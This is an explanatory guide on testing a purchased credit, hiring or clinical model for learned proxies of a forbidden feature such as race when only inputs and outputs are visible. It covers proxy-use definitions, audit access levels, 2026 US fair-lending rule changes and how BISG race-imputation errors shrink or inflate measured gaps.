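# How to test whether a vendor's AI model uses proxies for a forbidden feature when you can see only its inputs and outputs

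## What a learned proxy is and what a deployer can observe

Banks, employers, insurers and hospitals buy many of the statistical models they use to help make decisions about people. Anti-discrimination law often forbids them to let race, sex or some other attribute affect a decision, so vendors usually leave the attribute out of the model's inputs. That is often not enough, because the remaining inputs can together contain the same information. The missing attribute is called the forbidden feature, written Z, and a proxy is an input or combination of inputs that stands in for it.

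Suppose a regional lender buys a credit-scoring model that takes in each applicant's income, debts, repayment history, postcode, occupation and perhaps two hundred other items, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Race is not an input, and the vendor can truthfully say so in the contract. The lender, which is the deployer because it applies the model to people, still wants to know whether race affects the scores. It asks an auditor to find out, but the auditor can't see the training data or inspect the model's internals.

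### How training produces a proxy

A classifier is a function that predicts an unknown category, such as whether a borrower will repay, from the known facts about a case. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. During training, the vendor's software adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the scores fit the known outcomes of past cases. Any combination of inputs that improves the fit gains weight, regardless of why it improves the fit.

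For a model to learn a proxy, therefore, Z must help predict the outcome in the training data, perhaps because past loan officers treated the groups differently or because the groups differ in inherited wealth. The other inputs must also predict Z when combined, which is likely once there are many of them. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing, where a visit to one particular site is only slightly more common among women, but a whole browsing history can identify a person's sex fairly well.

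Suppose each input follows a bell curve in both groups, with averages only 0.2 standard deviations apart, and the inputs are independent within each group. If the groups are equally large, guessing a person's group from one input is right 54% of the time. Combining k inputs widens the gap by a factor of √k, so accuracy rises to 69% with 25 inputs, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so accuracy grows more slowly, but a review that examined the inputs one at a time would still find none of them suspicious.

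A small example shows why deleting the forbidden feature's column does not help. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers are split equally between groups A and B. Ten per cent of A and 20% of B defaulted, regardless of where they lived. Nine in ten of A live in the north of the town, and nine in ten of B live in the south. A model that receives group membership predicts a default risk of 10% for A and 20% for B. It gives the address no weight, because the address adds no information once the group is known.

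Now the vendor deletes the group column and retrains the model, which then predicts default from address. The north holds 450 members of A, of whom 45 defaulted, and 50 members of B, of whom 10 defaulted, so its default rate is 11%. The same calculation for the south gives 19%. The new model predicts an average of 11.8% for A and 18.2% for B, so 6.4 of the original 10 points of difference remain. If the data also include a second input that is as closely tied to group membership as address is, and independent of address within each group, 7.8 points remain. A member of A who lives in the south gets a prediction of about 19% instead of 10%.

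*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes this as discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a test that is equivalent in practice replaces the explicit test for group membership. Its best-known example is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. It also cites a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer hid very little. Such an encoding can have an effect even if nobody has noticed it. The paper is the usual reference for the idea, though *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) credits work from 2008, which *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) attributes to Pedreshi and colleagues.

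Deleting the proxy as well can discard useful information, since a postcode may carry information about a loan that has nothing to do with race. *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) points out that removing both columns loses this information while leaving other proxies in place. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Nirek Sharma of the lending company Upstart gives the similar example of credit history length, which is useful to an underwriter but is also a fairly good indicator of an applicant's age. He reports that some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Such a list can catch a single revealing input but does little to catch a combination of inputs that each look harmless.

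A language model used to screen résumés can learn proxies even if the vendor never trained it on hiring records. It learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from very large amounts of text, and whatever it associates with a hobby or a mother tongue comes from that text. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes, but no names. The language models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980, where 1 is perfect. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify ethnicity from the languages alone. Across 18 models, hiring outcomes favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The researchers picked the markers from common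 stereotypes, so real résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity and gender.

### Encoding, use and disparity

People who suspect a proxy tend to conflate three claims: that the model encodes Z, that it uses Z, and that outcomes differ by Z. Each claim needs different evidence. A model can encode Z without using it, use Z without outcomes differing by Z, or produce outcomes that differ by Z without using it.

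A neural network computes in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given case are its activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an input, typically the activations at one chosen layer. A model encodes Z if someone can recover Z from these internal numbers better than chance. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* and add that whether a model encodes Z depends on the people in the test data as well as on the model. The model uses Z if the encoded information changes the output. A disparity is a difference between groups in the decisions or scores.

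Medical imaging provides an example of features that are encoded but not detectably used. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), Ritvij Sharma (no connection with the lending paper) took embeddings of retinal photographs, removed the directions that tracked age and sex, retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left, and measured the loss in AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With embeddings from the RETFound model, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.022 for glaucoma but only 0.005 for hypertension. Both tests used the same photographs and embeddings, so the encoding of age and sex was also the same.

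To test whether chance could explain such a loss, Sharma repeated the removal 100 times with ages and sexes shuffled at random among the patients. This gives a p-value, the probability of a loss at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. For hypertension the p-value was 0.78, meaning that roughly 78 of the 100 shuffled removals caused at least as large a loss as the real one. For glaucoma it was 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles.

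A high p-value does not prove that the effect is zero, since a small study can miss a small effect. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a study of chest X-rays, Askari and Golnari (2026) therefore call an association absent only if its whole confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, lies inside a narrow band around zero. Similarly, if one predictor fails to recover Z from an embedding, another may succeed, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes for insurers.

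A model can encode a feature more strongly than another model does and still rely on it less. On a second set of retinal photographs, Sharma found that the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than RETFound, but removing age and sex lowered its score more (0.090 against 0.057). The 

reliance depended on how closely the diagnosis correlated with age in the data used to train the final classifier.

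It is easy to construct a case where a decision-maker uses a forbidden feature but selects from each group at the same rate. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups, but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Group membership decides how the company treats each applicant, but an auditor who compared only the hiring rates would not detect this.

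Vendors will usually argue that their model's outputs correlate with the forbidden feature only because legitimate signs do. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women, so a model that responds only to signs of a tumour will flag more women than men. Parikh and colleagues stress that such a model will also encode sex, because the signs of disease correlate with it, even if the model doesn't use sex as a shortcut. Statistics alone will not settle whether a given input counts as a legitimate sign or a proxy, because that depends on how the terms are defined.

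This is also why a buyer should hesitate to demand a model with no trace of Z. If 10% of one group and 20% of another default, then under any rule that declines both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 10 percentage points. When Parikh and colleagues forced a model's internal representation to be nearly the same for both groups in a census income dataset, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the gap in error rates between the groups rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

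### What each level of access permits

Auditors have three kinds of methods. In a dependence test, they check whether outputs vary with Z, either overall or among people who match on allowed factors such as income. In a paired input test, they submit two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict Z from activations or another representation. Which methods auditors can use depends on what the vendor provides.

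| What the auditor has | Dependence tests | Paired input tests | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions only | Yes, on past applicants | No | No |
| Queries that return labels | Yes, on any sample of cases | Yes, but only changes that cross the cut-off are visible | No |
| Queries that return scores or token probabilities | Yes, with finer detail | Yes, including small shifts | Only on the scores |
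| Queries plus embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes, to show encoding |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, at every layer, and the auditor can erase Z and watch the output |

The lender already has the logs and needs nobody's permission to study them, but they don't show what would have happened to the same applicant at a different address. Queries can test this. Because race is not an input, however, the auditor cannot change it directly and has to change the inputs that carry information about it. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) makes the same point about the popular plots that show how a model's output changes with each input, which cover only the explicit inputs and can miss discrimination through a proxy altogether.

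It is worth negotiating with the vendor for access to scores as well as decisions. If the cut-off is 0.60 and a change of postcode moves an applicant from 0.71 to 0.64, an auditor who sees only "approve" will miss the change. For a language model, the equivalent of a score is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, such as "yes" or "no". Sharma shows what an auditor can learn from scores alone. Among patients without the disease, a real link between age and illness cannot explain why older people score higher, so a correlation between age and score in this group is a warning sign. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.30 in the retinal dataset where diagnosis and age were most closely linked, and 0.07 to 0.11 in the other retinal dataset. It was not possible to tell from the scores where the dependence on age came from.

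Some language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, so reading it does not show the model's internal workings. Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can rationalise a biased decision without revealing the cause. In their own tests, asking for a short explanation did not reliably make the decisions fairer and sometimes widened the gaps.

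The literature on auditing uses coarser names for these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access black-box when the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, white-box when the auditor has the weights and activations, and grey-box when the auditor has something in between, such as embeddings or token probabilities. It adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documents. Seeing a credit score that the product returns to every customer still counts as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the largest AI systems often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion.

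Researchers disagree about how much a deployer loses by relying on black-box access. Casper and colleagues object that there are too many possible inputs to search, that results depend on which queries the auditor thought of, and that a system can pass simple statistical tests even if its reasoning is biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum to insist on, since it at least yields concrete evidence about the system. These positions are compatible, and whether black-box access is enough depends on which claim the auditor wants to establish.

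Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups and had simulated auditors estimate the gaps. For all but the smallest auditing models, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is encouraging for a lender that can send many queries but can't see inside the model. However, the gap they measured is a disparity, which is a property of the outputs, so we would expect outputs to be enough to estimate it. The experiment leaves open how much access an auditor needs to show that a model uses a proxy.

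Goyal and colleagues also simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only labels did no better than chance at telling these answers from honest ones, with an AUC of about 0.50 however many queries the auditor sent. Seeing the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the last hidden layer as well raised it by another 0.06.

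## Deciding what would count as a violation

The lender's auditor can't choose a test until someone decides what the model must not do. US anti-discrimination law recognizes two kinds of violation, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and either can occur without the other.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means deciding a case based on the forbidden feature or a proxy for it. Disparate impact means following a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. In the classic impact case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion even though the diploma had little to do with competence in the new job (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, 2018).

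A treatment claim is causal. It holds if changing only the forbidden feature Z changes the model's output, so that f(x, z) ≠ f(x, z′), where f is the model and x is all the other inputs. If Z is not an input, the auditor can vary it only through its proxies.

An impact claim starts from a difference between the model's approval rates for groups A and B, P(approve | A) and P(approve | B), whatever caused it. The lender may then justify the difference. Auditors can build part of that justification into the test by comparing P(approve | X, A) with P(approve | X, B), where X stands for allowed factors such as income. Those factors can't explain any gap that remains.

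The legal question is broader than this. Until July 2026, the official commentary on US credit rules allowed a justified practice only if the lender could not reasonably meet the same business need by means with less disparate impact (reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). To check that, an auditor needs alternative models to compare with the vendor's. Sharma notes that some writers think a lender may reject a model with less disparate impact if it is also less accurate.

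Lawyers also tie disparate treatment to intent, which an auditor can't learn by querying the model. An audit can show that a model uses a proxy, but evidence of why the vendor built it that way, or why the lender kept it, has to come from people and documents.

### Proxy use as association plus influence

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the definition closest to what the lender wants to know. Under this definition, a model has proxy use of Z if the result of some intermediate step in its computation is strongly associated with Z and changing that result can change the model's output.

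Datta and colleagues give examples of a bank that sees applicants' postcodes. If the bank lends only in mostly white postcodes, the step "is this a mostly white postcode?" meets both conditions. If it instead lends only in a set of suburbs, some mostly white and some mostly Black, they don't count this as proxy use. The postcode still decides every application and could still reveal race, but the step the bank computes, "is this one of our suburbs?", does not track race.

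A bank can also hide its use of a proxy by approving each group at the same rate. In a variant of another of their examples, postcode perfectly predicts race, and half of each group is keen to borrow. The bank approves keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant applicants from Black postcodes, expecting the reluctant ones to turn the loan down. It approves 50% of each group, so an auditor who compares overall rates finds no difference. Among keen applicants, however, it approves 100% of those who are white and 0% of those who are Black.

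Since real proxies are imperfect, the full definition has two thresholds. For a step with result C, the strength of the association is

d(C, Z) = 1 − [H(C | Z) + H(Z | C)] / H(C, Z),

where H measures uncertainty. It is 1 if each of C and Z fully determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. In the town described earlier, where nine in ten of each group live on their own side, address has a d of only 0.36, although it identifies a person's group correctly 90% of the time. The formula counts uncertainty in both directions because many inputs together usually predict Z, so a one-way definition would condemn almost every model.

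The influence of C is the probability that the decision changes when one randomly chosen person's value of C is replaced with another's. In the example with keen and reluctant borrowers, the influence is 0.5 if the groups are equally large, because half of the swaps replace one race with the other and each of those reverses the decision. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if one of its steps has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

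An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't apply this definition as written. For example, one program might return a score based on income, while another estimates race from the postcode, adds the estimate to the same income score and then subtracts it. Both return the same score for every applicant, so the auditor can't distinguish them with any number of queries. But the second program has proxy use, because changing the estimate in only one of the two places would change the output.

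In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of a violation that depends only on how outputs relate to inputs can meet four reasonable requirements together. Direct use of Z must count as a violation, and so must replacing Z with a perfect predictor of it. Adding an input that the model ignores must not change the result, and a model whose inputs are unrelated to Z must pass.

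I would not give much weight to programs that add a guess at Z and then subtract it, since the guess changes nobody's score. A deployer can settle for the more modest claim that information about Z in the inputs changes the output. Black-box tests can address that claim, but they won't identify the step responsible, and knowing that step would help in deciding whether the use is acceptable.

Yeom and colleagues adapted the definition to linear regression, where the score is a weighted sum β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A sum has no obvious steps, so in their version a component can include any fraction of each term, from none to all. Association is the squared correlation between the component and Z, and influence is the component's variance divided by the score's variance. These definitions make the search fast (under a second on their data), but it still requires the weights β, which a vendor may not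 disclose.

### Choosing the allowed factors

Neither version of the definition determines which proxies are acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that to human judgement, and they note that US law does not treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when these correlate strongly with race. In a dependence test, the tester makes this judgement by listing the allowed factors.

The list of allowed factors can decide whether a model passes. In the town example, the model whose only input is address has a gap of 6.4 percentage points if address is not an allowed factor. If address is allowed, the gap is zero, because two people on the same side of town always get the same prediction. More generally, a vendor who persuades the auditor to allow every input is guaranteed a pass, because a model that gives the same answer to the same inputs can't show a gap between people who match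 on all of them. If the list is empty, the test flags every difference between the groups, including one that income fully explains.

One way to choose is to ask whether a factor still predicts the outcome within each group. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Address fits that definition in the town example, because default rates within each group were the same on both sides of town. Income would normally predict repayment within both groups, so it would not fit.

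Many inputs, such as postcode, are mixed. If the vendor defends postcode because it reflects falling house prices, the auditor can put local house prices on the list and leave postcode off it. Convention also affects what counts as a violation. Credit scores differ between groups, but Sharma reports that lenders accept them as posing no disparate treatment risk.

Allowed inputs can also reveal more about Z together than separately. Suppose an allowed input is a noisy copy of Z, and another input contains only the noise. The noise is harmless by itself, but a model that combines the two inputs can recover Z exactly. Yeom and colleagues therefore exempt a component that includes an allowed input only if the rest of the component is not a proxy and the whole component is not much more strongly associated with Z than the allowed input is.

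Researchers tested the effect of exempting an input on the Strategic Subject List, a model that Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they fitted a linear regression to its scores for 290,085 people, using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in scores, so it could have missed a proxy in the other 20%. With no exemption, they found a component of the regression with an association with race of 0.04 and an influence of about 0.04. Once they exempted gang membership, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. An auditor who had set the thresholds for association and influence at 0.04 would have reported proxy use without the exemption and none with it.

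These associations are weak, and Yeom and colleagues read them as consistent with a model that doesn't discriminate. But whether gang membership is a fair input is a question about policing that running the algorithm can't answer. The auditor should get such questions settled before seeing any results, because otherwise it is too easy to keep adding factors until the gap disappears.

### When the target is the proxy

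So far we have not questioned the outcome that the model predicts, which can be a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in a 2019 study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future health-care costs rather than medical need, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) note in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

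Suppose two equally ill patients would cost $10,000 and $8,000 because the first has better access to care, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. A perfectly accurate model admits only the first. The model passes if the auditor's allowed factor is future cost, since patients with equal costs get equal scores, but it fails if the allowed factor is illness. Race helps predict spending among equally ill patients, so training also rewards the model for finding proxies for race. Checking whether a factor predicts cost within each group won't expose this problem, because that check doesn't test whether cost is the right outcome to predict.

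Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should examine who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. I think this is right, and it takes a deployer little effort. The vendor can usually say what the model predicts even if it won't disclose how.

### A forbidden feature that is not demographic

A hospital might buy a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warning is useful only if it comes before staff recognize the danger themselves. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, someone orders a blood culture or starts antibiotics, and this appears in the patient's record. A model that sees those entries can score well just by picking up on the doctor's suspicion. Kamran and colleagues examined this concern in a hospital sepsis model in 2024.

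Here Z is whether clinicians already suspect sepsis. No anti-discrimination law forbids using it, but the hospital has a good reason to forbid it. The allowed factors are signs of the patient's condition, such as temperature and blood pressure. Some entries need to be split because they also reflect what the doctor suspects. For example, the result of an unusual blood test is evidence about the patient, but the fact that somebody ordered it is evidence of the doctor's suspicions.

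The hospital could compare the model's accuracy before and after the first order for a blood culture. If AUC fell from 0.80 on all predictions to 0.60 on those made before the order, that would be a warning sign but not proof, because patients are also less visibly ill early on. Adding an order to a record without changing the vital signs would isolate the order's effect on the prediction.

### What the law asks in December 2026

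US federal policy on disparate impact has changed sharply. In April 2024, federal agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes and so produce discriminatory outcomes. A year later, the president ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

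The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on credit discrimination, followed in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concluded that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims, because the statute contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the amended commentary that NCLC quotes, the statute still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people.

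Opponents of the rule point to some fifty years of contrary interpretation by regulators and courts, though the Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. At least two lawsuits challenge the rule: one by the National Fair Housing Alliance in Washington, and one filed in Massachusetts on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

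The lender can't drop its impact tests, however. NCLC, which opposes the rule, notes that borrowers can still bring impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover disparate impact. Depending on the state, the lender could therefore face an impact claim for using a credit model on mortgages but not for using the same model on car loans.

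In employment, the *Griggs* ruling still allows impact claims under federal law, whatever the agencies choose to enforce. New York City requires bias audits for certain automated hiring tools. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California regulators say existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, and that employers there remain liable for decisions made or heavily influenced by a tool they bought. It also describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, which estimated that equal recommendation rates would have advanced about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates. This evidence of a disparity doesn't by itself show whether the tool used a proxy for race.

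The European Union's AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to identify the groups affected, assess the risks to them and arrange for redress. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported in August 2026 that the EU had postponed the relevant requirements while it completed the standards and guidance.

### Writing the specification

The deployer should write down its decisions before testing starts. The entries below are examples, and a lender or hospital would have to judge for itself which thresholds to use.

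| Item | Lender's mortgage model | Hospital's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Race | Whether clinicians already suspect sepsis |
| Violation | An unexplained gap in approvals between two groups | A score that rises because staff have begun to act |
| Allowed factors | Income, debts, repayment history | Vital signs, results of routine blood tests |
| Not allowed as explanations | Postcode, occupation | Orders for cultures or extra tests, antibiotics |
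| Smallest effect that matters | 3 percentage points among applicants with the same allowed factors | 2 percentage points of predicted risk when only an order changes |
| Chance of flagging a model with no effect | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of clearing a model with the smallest effect that matters | 2.5% | 2.5% |

It helps to express the smallest effect as a number of people. A difference of three percentage points means 30 more refusals for every 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group. Some auditors instead use the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which compares the groups' selection rates as a ratio.

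The error rates determine how much data the auditor needs. Suppose the lender approves about 70% of applicants, and the auditor computes a 95% confidence interval for the gap. The auditor clears the model if the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero, flags it if the interval excludes zero and extends beyond 3 points, and otherwise collects more data. About 6,100 applicants from each group would give the lender's error rates in the table, before any adjustment for matching on income and the other allowed factors. Halving the smallest effect to 1.5 points would require four times as many applicants.

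The 5% applies to a single comparison. If the auditor makes six independent comparisons at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%, so the specification should also list every comparison in advance and set a stricter level for each.

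## Obtaining group labels and screening the inputs

To test whether approvals differ by race, an auditor must know or estimate each applicant's race. The lender already has this information for mortgages, because US law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report it. For car loans and most other consumer credit, the law generally forbids lenders to ask, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The hospital with the sepsis model has an easier task because its records show when someone first ordered a blood culture.

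### Where labels come from

The most direct source of group labels is a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a measurement system in regular use, treats such a survey as the best available ground truth, though an imperfect one because people choose whether to answer. If refused applicants from one group are especially unlikely to reply, the survey will make that group's approval rate look too high.

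A tester can also match applicants to a dataset that already records race. Researchers have matched US tax records to voter registrations to compare how often the tax authority audits taxpayers of each race. But most states don't ask voters for their race, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Six southern states do, and even there the match covers only registered voters.

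An auditor who doesn't have group labels has to impute them, which means estimating them from other information. LinkedIn, for example, infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates, while Airbnb has people judge a user's perceived race from names and photographs. For race in the United States, the usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines surname and address.

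### A BISG calculation

BISG starts from census figures on the racial make-up of each surname and updates them with the applicant's location. For surname s, area g and race r, Bayes' rule gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all races r′. P(g | r) is the share of the country's people of race r who live in the area, which is not the same as the area's racial mix.

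Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 25% are Black and 5% belong to other races. The applicant's neighbourhood has 2,000 white residents, 2,000 Black residents and 1,000 others, in a country with 200 million white people, 40 million Black people and 100 million others. The neighbourhood holds 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people, 5 in 100,000 of its Black people and 1 in 100,000 of the others. Multiplying the surname shares by 1, 5 and 1 gives 0.70, 1.25 and 0.05, which add up to 2. Dividing each by 2 gives a 35% chance that the applicant is white, 62.5% Black and 2.5% another race, whereas the surname alone would have suggested a white applicant.

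*The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), by Edgeworth Economics, a consultancy critical of the method, gives an example from the CFPB's case against the car lender Ally. In a Washington neighbourhood that was 67.2% white and 11.7% Black, BISG gave a Ms Smith a 74.7% chance of being white and a 20.4% chance of being Black. The CFPB added up such probabilities across all borrowers to estimate how many belonged to each group, rather than assigning Ms Smith to the more likely race.

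The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. If a surname is missing from the census table, standard BISG relies on location alone, though *ℓBISG* (2026) describes newer variants that make up for the missing entry. *ℓBISG* also finds that adding first names improves the estimates, whereas *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* finds that they add very little.

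The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) reports that BISG is more accurate than surname or address alone. Its accuracy still varies a great deal between groups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter files from the six states that record race to check a version that also uses first names. That version correctly classified about 91% of white voters and 77% of Black voters, but only 65% of Asian men and 55% of Asian women.

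Marriage explains part of the gap between Asian men and women, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike examined Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and now shared it with a man of another race living at the same address. The method correctly identified 11% of them as Hispanic from their current surname and 51% from their earlier one. Women who shared a surname with a partner of another race also differed politically from other women of their own race, so the errors did not average out. A lender would have the same problem if these women's incomes or credit histories differed too.

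### How labelling errors hide a gap

If labelling errors are unrelated to the model's decision, they make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B, but 10% of the people labelled A belong to B and 30% of those labelled B belong to A. The auditor sees approval rates of 79% and 73%, so a gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6. In general, the auditor sees the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (here, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6).

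Dividing by 0.6 corrects the estimate, but it also magnifies the random noise. Detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes about 2.8 times as many applicants. To meet the lender's specification, the test would then need about 17,000 applicants per group instead of 6,100.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied this problem in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. In a paired-ad audit, the auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience and compares who sees them. One might offer a job and the other might be neutral. Anything that affects both equally, such as who is online, cancels out. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor builds an audience half Black and half white and counts how many people from each half saw each advertisement.

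The researchers simulated the advertisements so that they would know the true skew. They took the labelling errors from real data by applying BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigning a race whenever its probability passed 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% were of other races. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black and 3% were of other races. As a result, an audience that was supposed to be half Black was about one-third Black.

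In one of their examples, the audience has 30,000 people and the platform normally shows an advertisement to 6.5% of them. It shows the job advertisement to Black people at 0.87 times that rate and to everyone else at 1.13 times that rate. With true labels, the auditor finds that 43% of the people who see the job advertisement are Black, against 50% for the neutral advertisement. The test statistic z, the difference divided by its standard error, is 4.07, above the 1.64 needed for significance. With BISG labels, the auditor finds 48% against 50%, and z is only 1.39, so the auditor would miss the skew.

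The correction works backwards from the counts. Of the 15,000 people labelled Black, about 7,470 are Black and 7,530 are not. Of the 15,000 labelled white, about 2,160 are Black and 12,840 are not. If the platform shows the job advertisement to a fraction a of Black people and a fraction b of everyone else, the auditor's two counts give two equations:

7,470a + 7,530b = 976

2,160a + 12,840b = 1,065

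Solving the equations gives a ≈ 5.7% and b ≈ 7.3%, which are the rates the researchers put into the simulation. The auditor can then estimate how many Black and white people saw each advertisement and repeat the test, which gives a z of about 3.7.

The corrected rates are more convincing than the corrected z. The second test treats the estimated numbers of Black and white viewers as actual counts, although solving the equations magnifies the noise in the original counts. When that noise is included, z returns to about 1.4. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects for the expected error but not for its variance. An auditor should use the correction to estimate the size of a gap, and use a larger sample or better labels to show that the gap is real. Raising the BISG cut-off from 50% to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%, but it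 also excluded more people.

### When errors exaggerate a gap

Imana and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, labelling errors always shrink the measured skew. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race. A model that uses address as a proxy for race violates this assumption, because BISG also uses address.

In the town described earlier, nine in ten of group A live in the north and nine in ten of group B in the south. Suppose a model approves 80% of northerners and 60% of southerners, regardless of group. It therefore approves 78% of A and 62% of B, a gap of 16 points. An auditor who labels everyone by address mislabels one person in ten and measures a gap of 20 points. If the model instead responded to group membership through other inputs, with the same true gap of 16, the auditor would measure a gap of 12.8 with the same labels.

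Xin and colleagues found both effects in real data. They linked North Carolina voters, whose race they knew, to car insurance premiums for their ZIP codes. Errors in imputed race varied with each ZIP code's racial mix and prosperity, so using imputed race could shrink or inflate the estimated disparities.

No formula can correct for labelling errors without further information. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) proved this for rankings in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*. Suppose everyone labelled as a man ranks above everyone labelled as a woman. If the labels are right, the ranking is as unfair as possible. But the labelling tool may have labelled high scorers as men, in which case the ranking could be perfectly fair. The data are identical in both cases, so the auditor needs some true labels or a defensible assumption about the errors.

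### Bounding the true gap

A small sample of true labels can narrow the range considerably. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) start with two estimates of the gap, both based on imputed probabilities for the whole dataset. The weighted estimate counts each person partly towards each group, as the CFPB did with Ms Smith. The regression estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the decisions against each person's probability of belonging to the group.

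Let D be the true gap, Y the decision, Z true group membership and p the imputed probability. With enough data, and if the probabilities are accurate on average,

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, Z | p)] / Var(Z)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, p | Z)] / Var(p).

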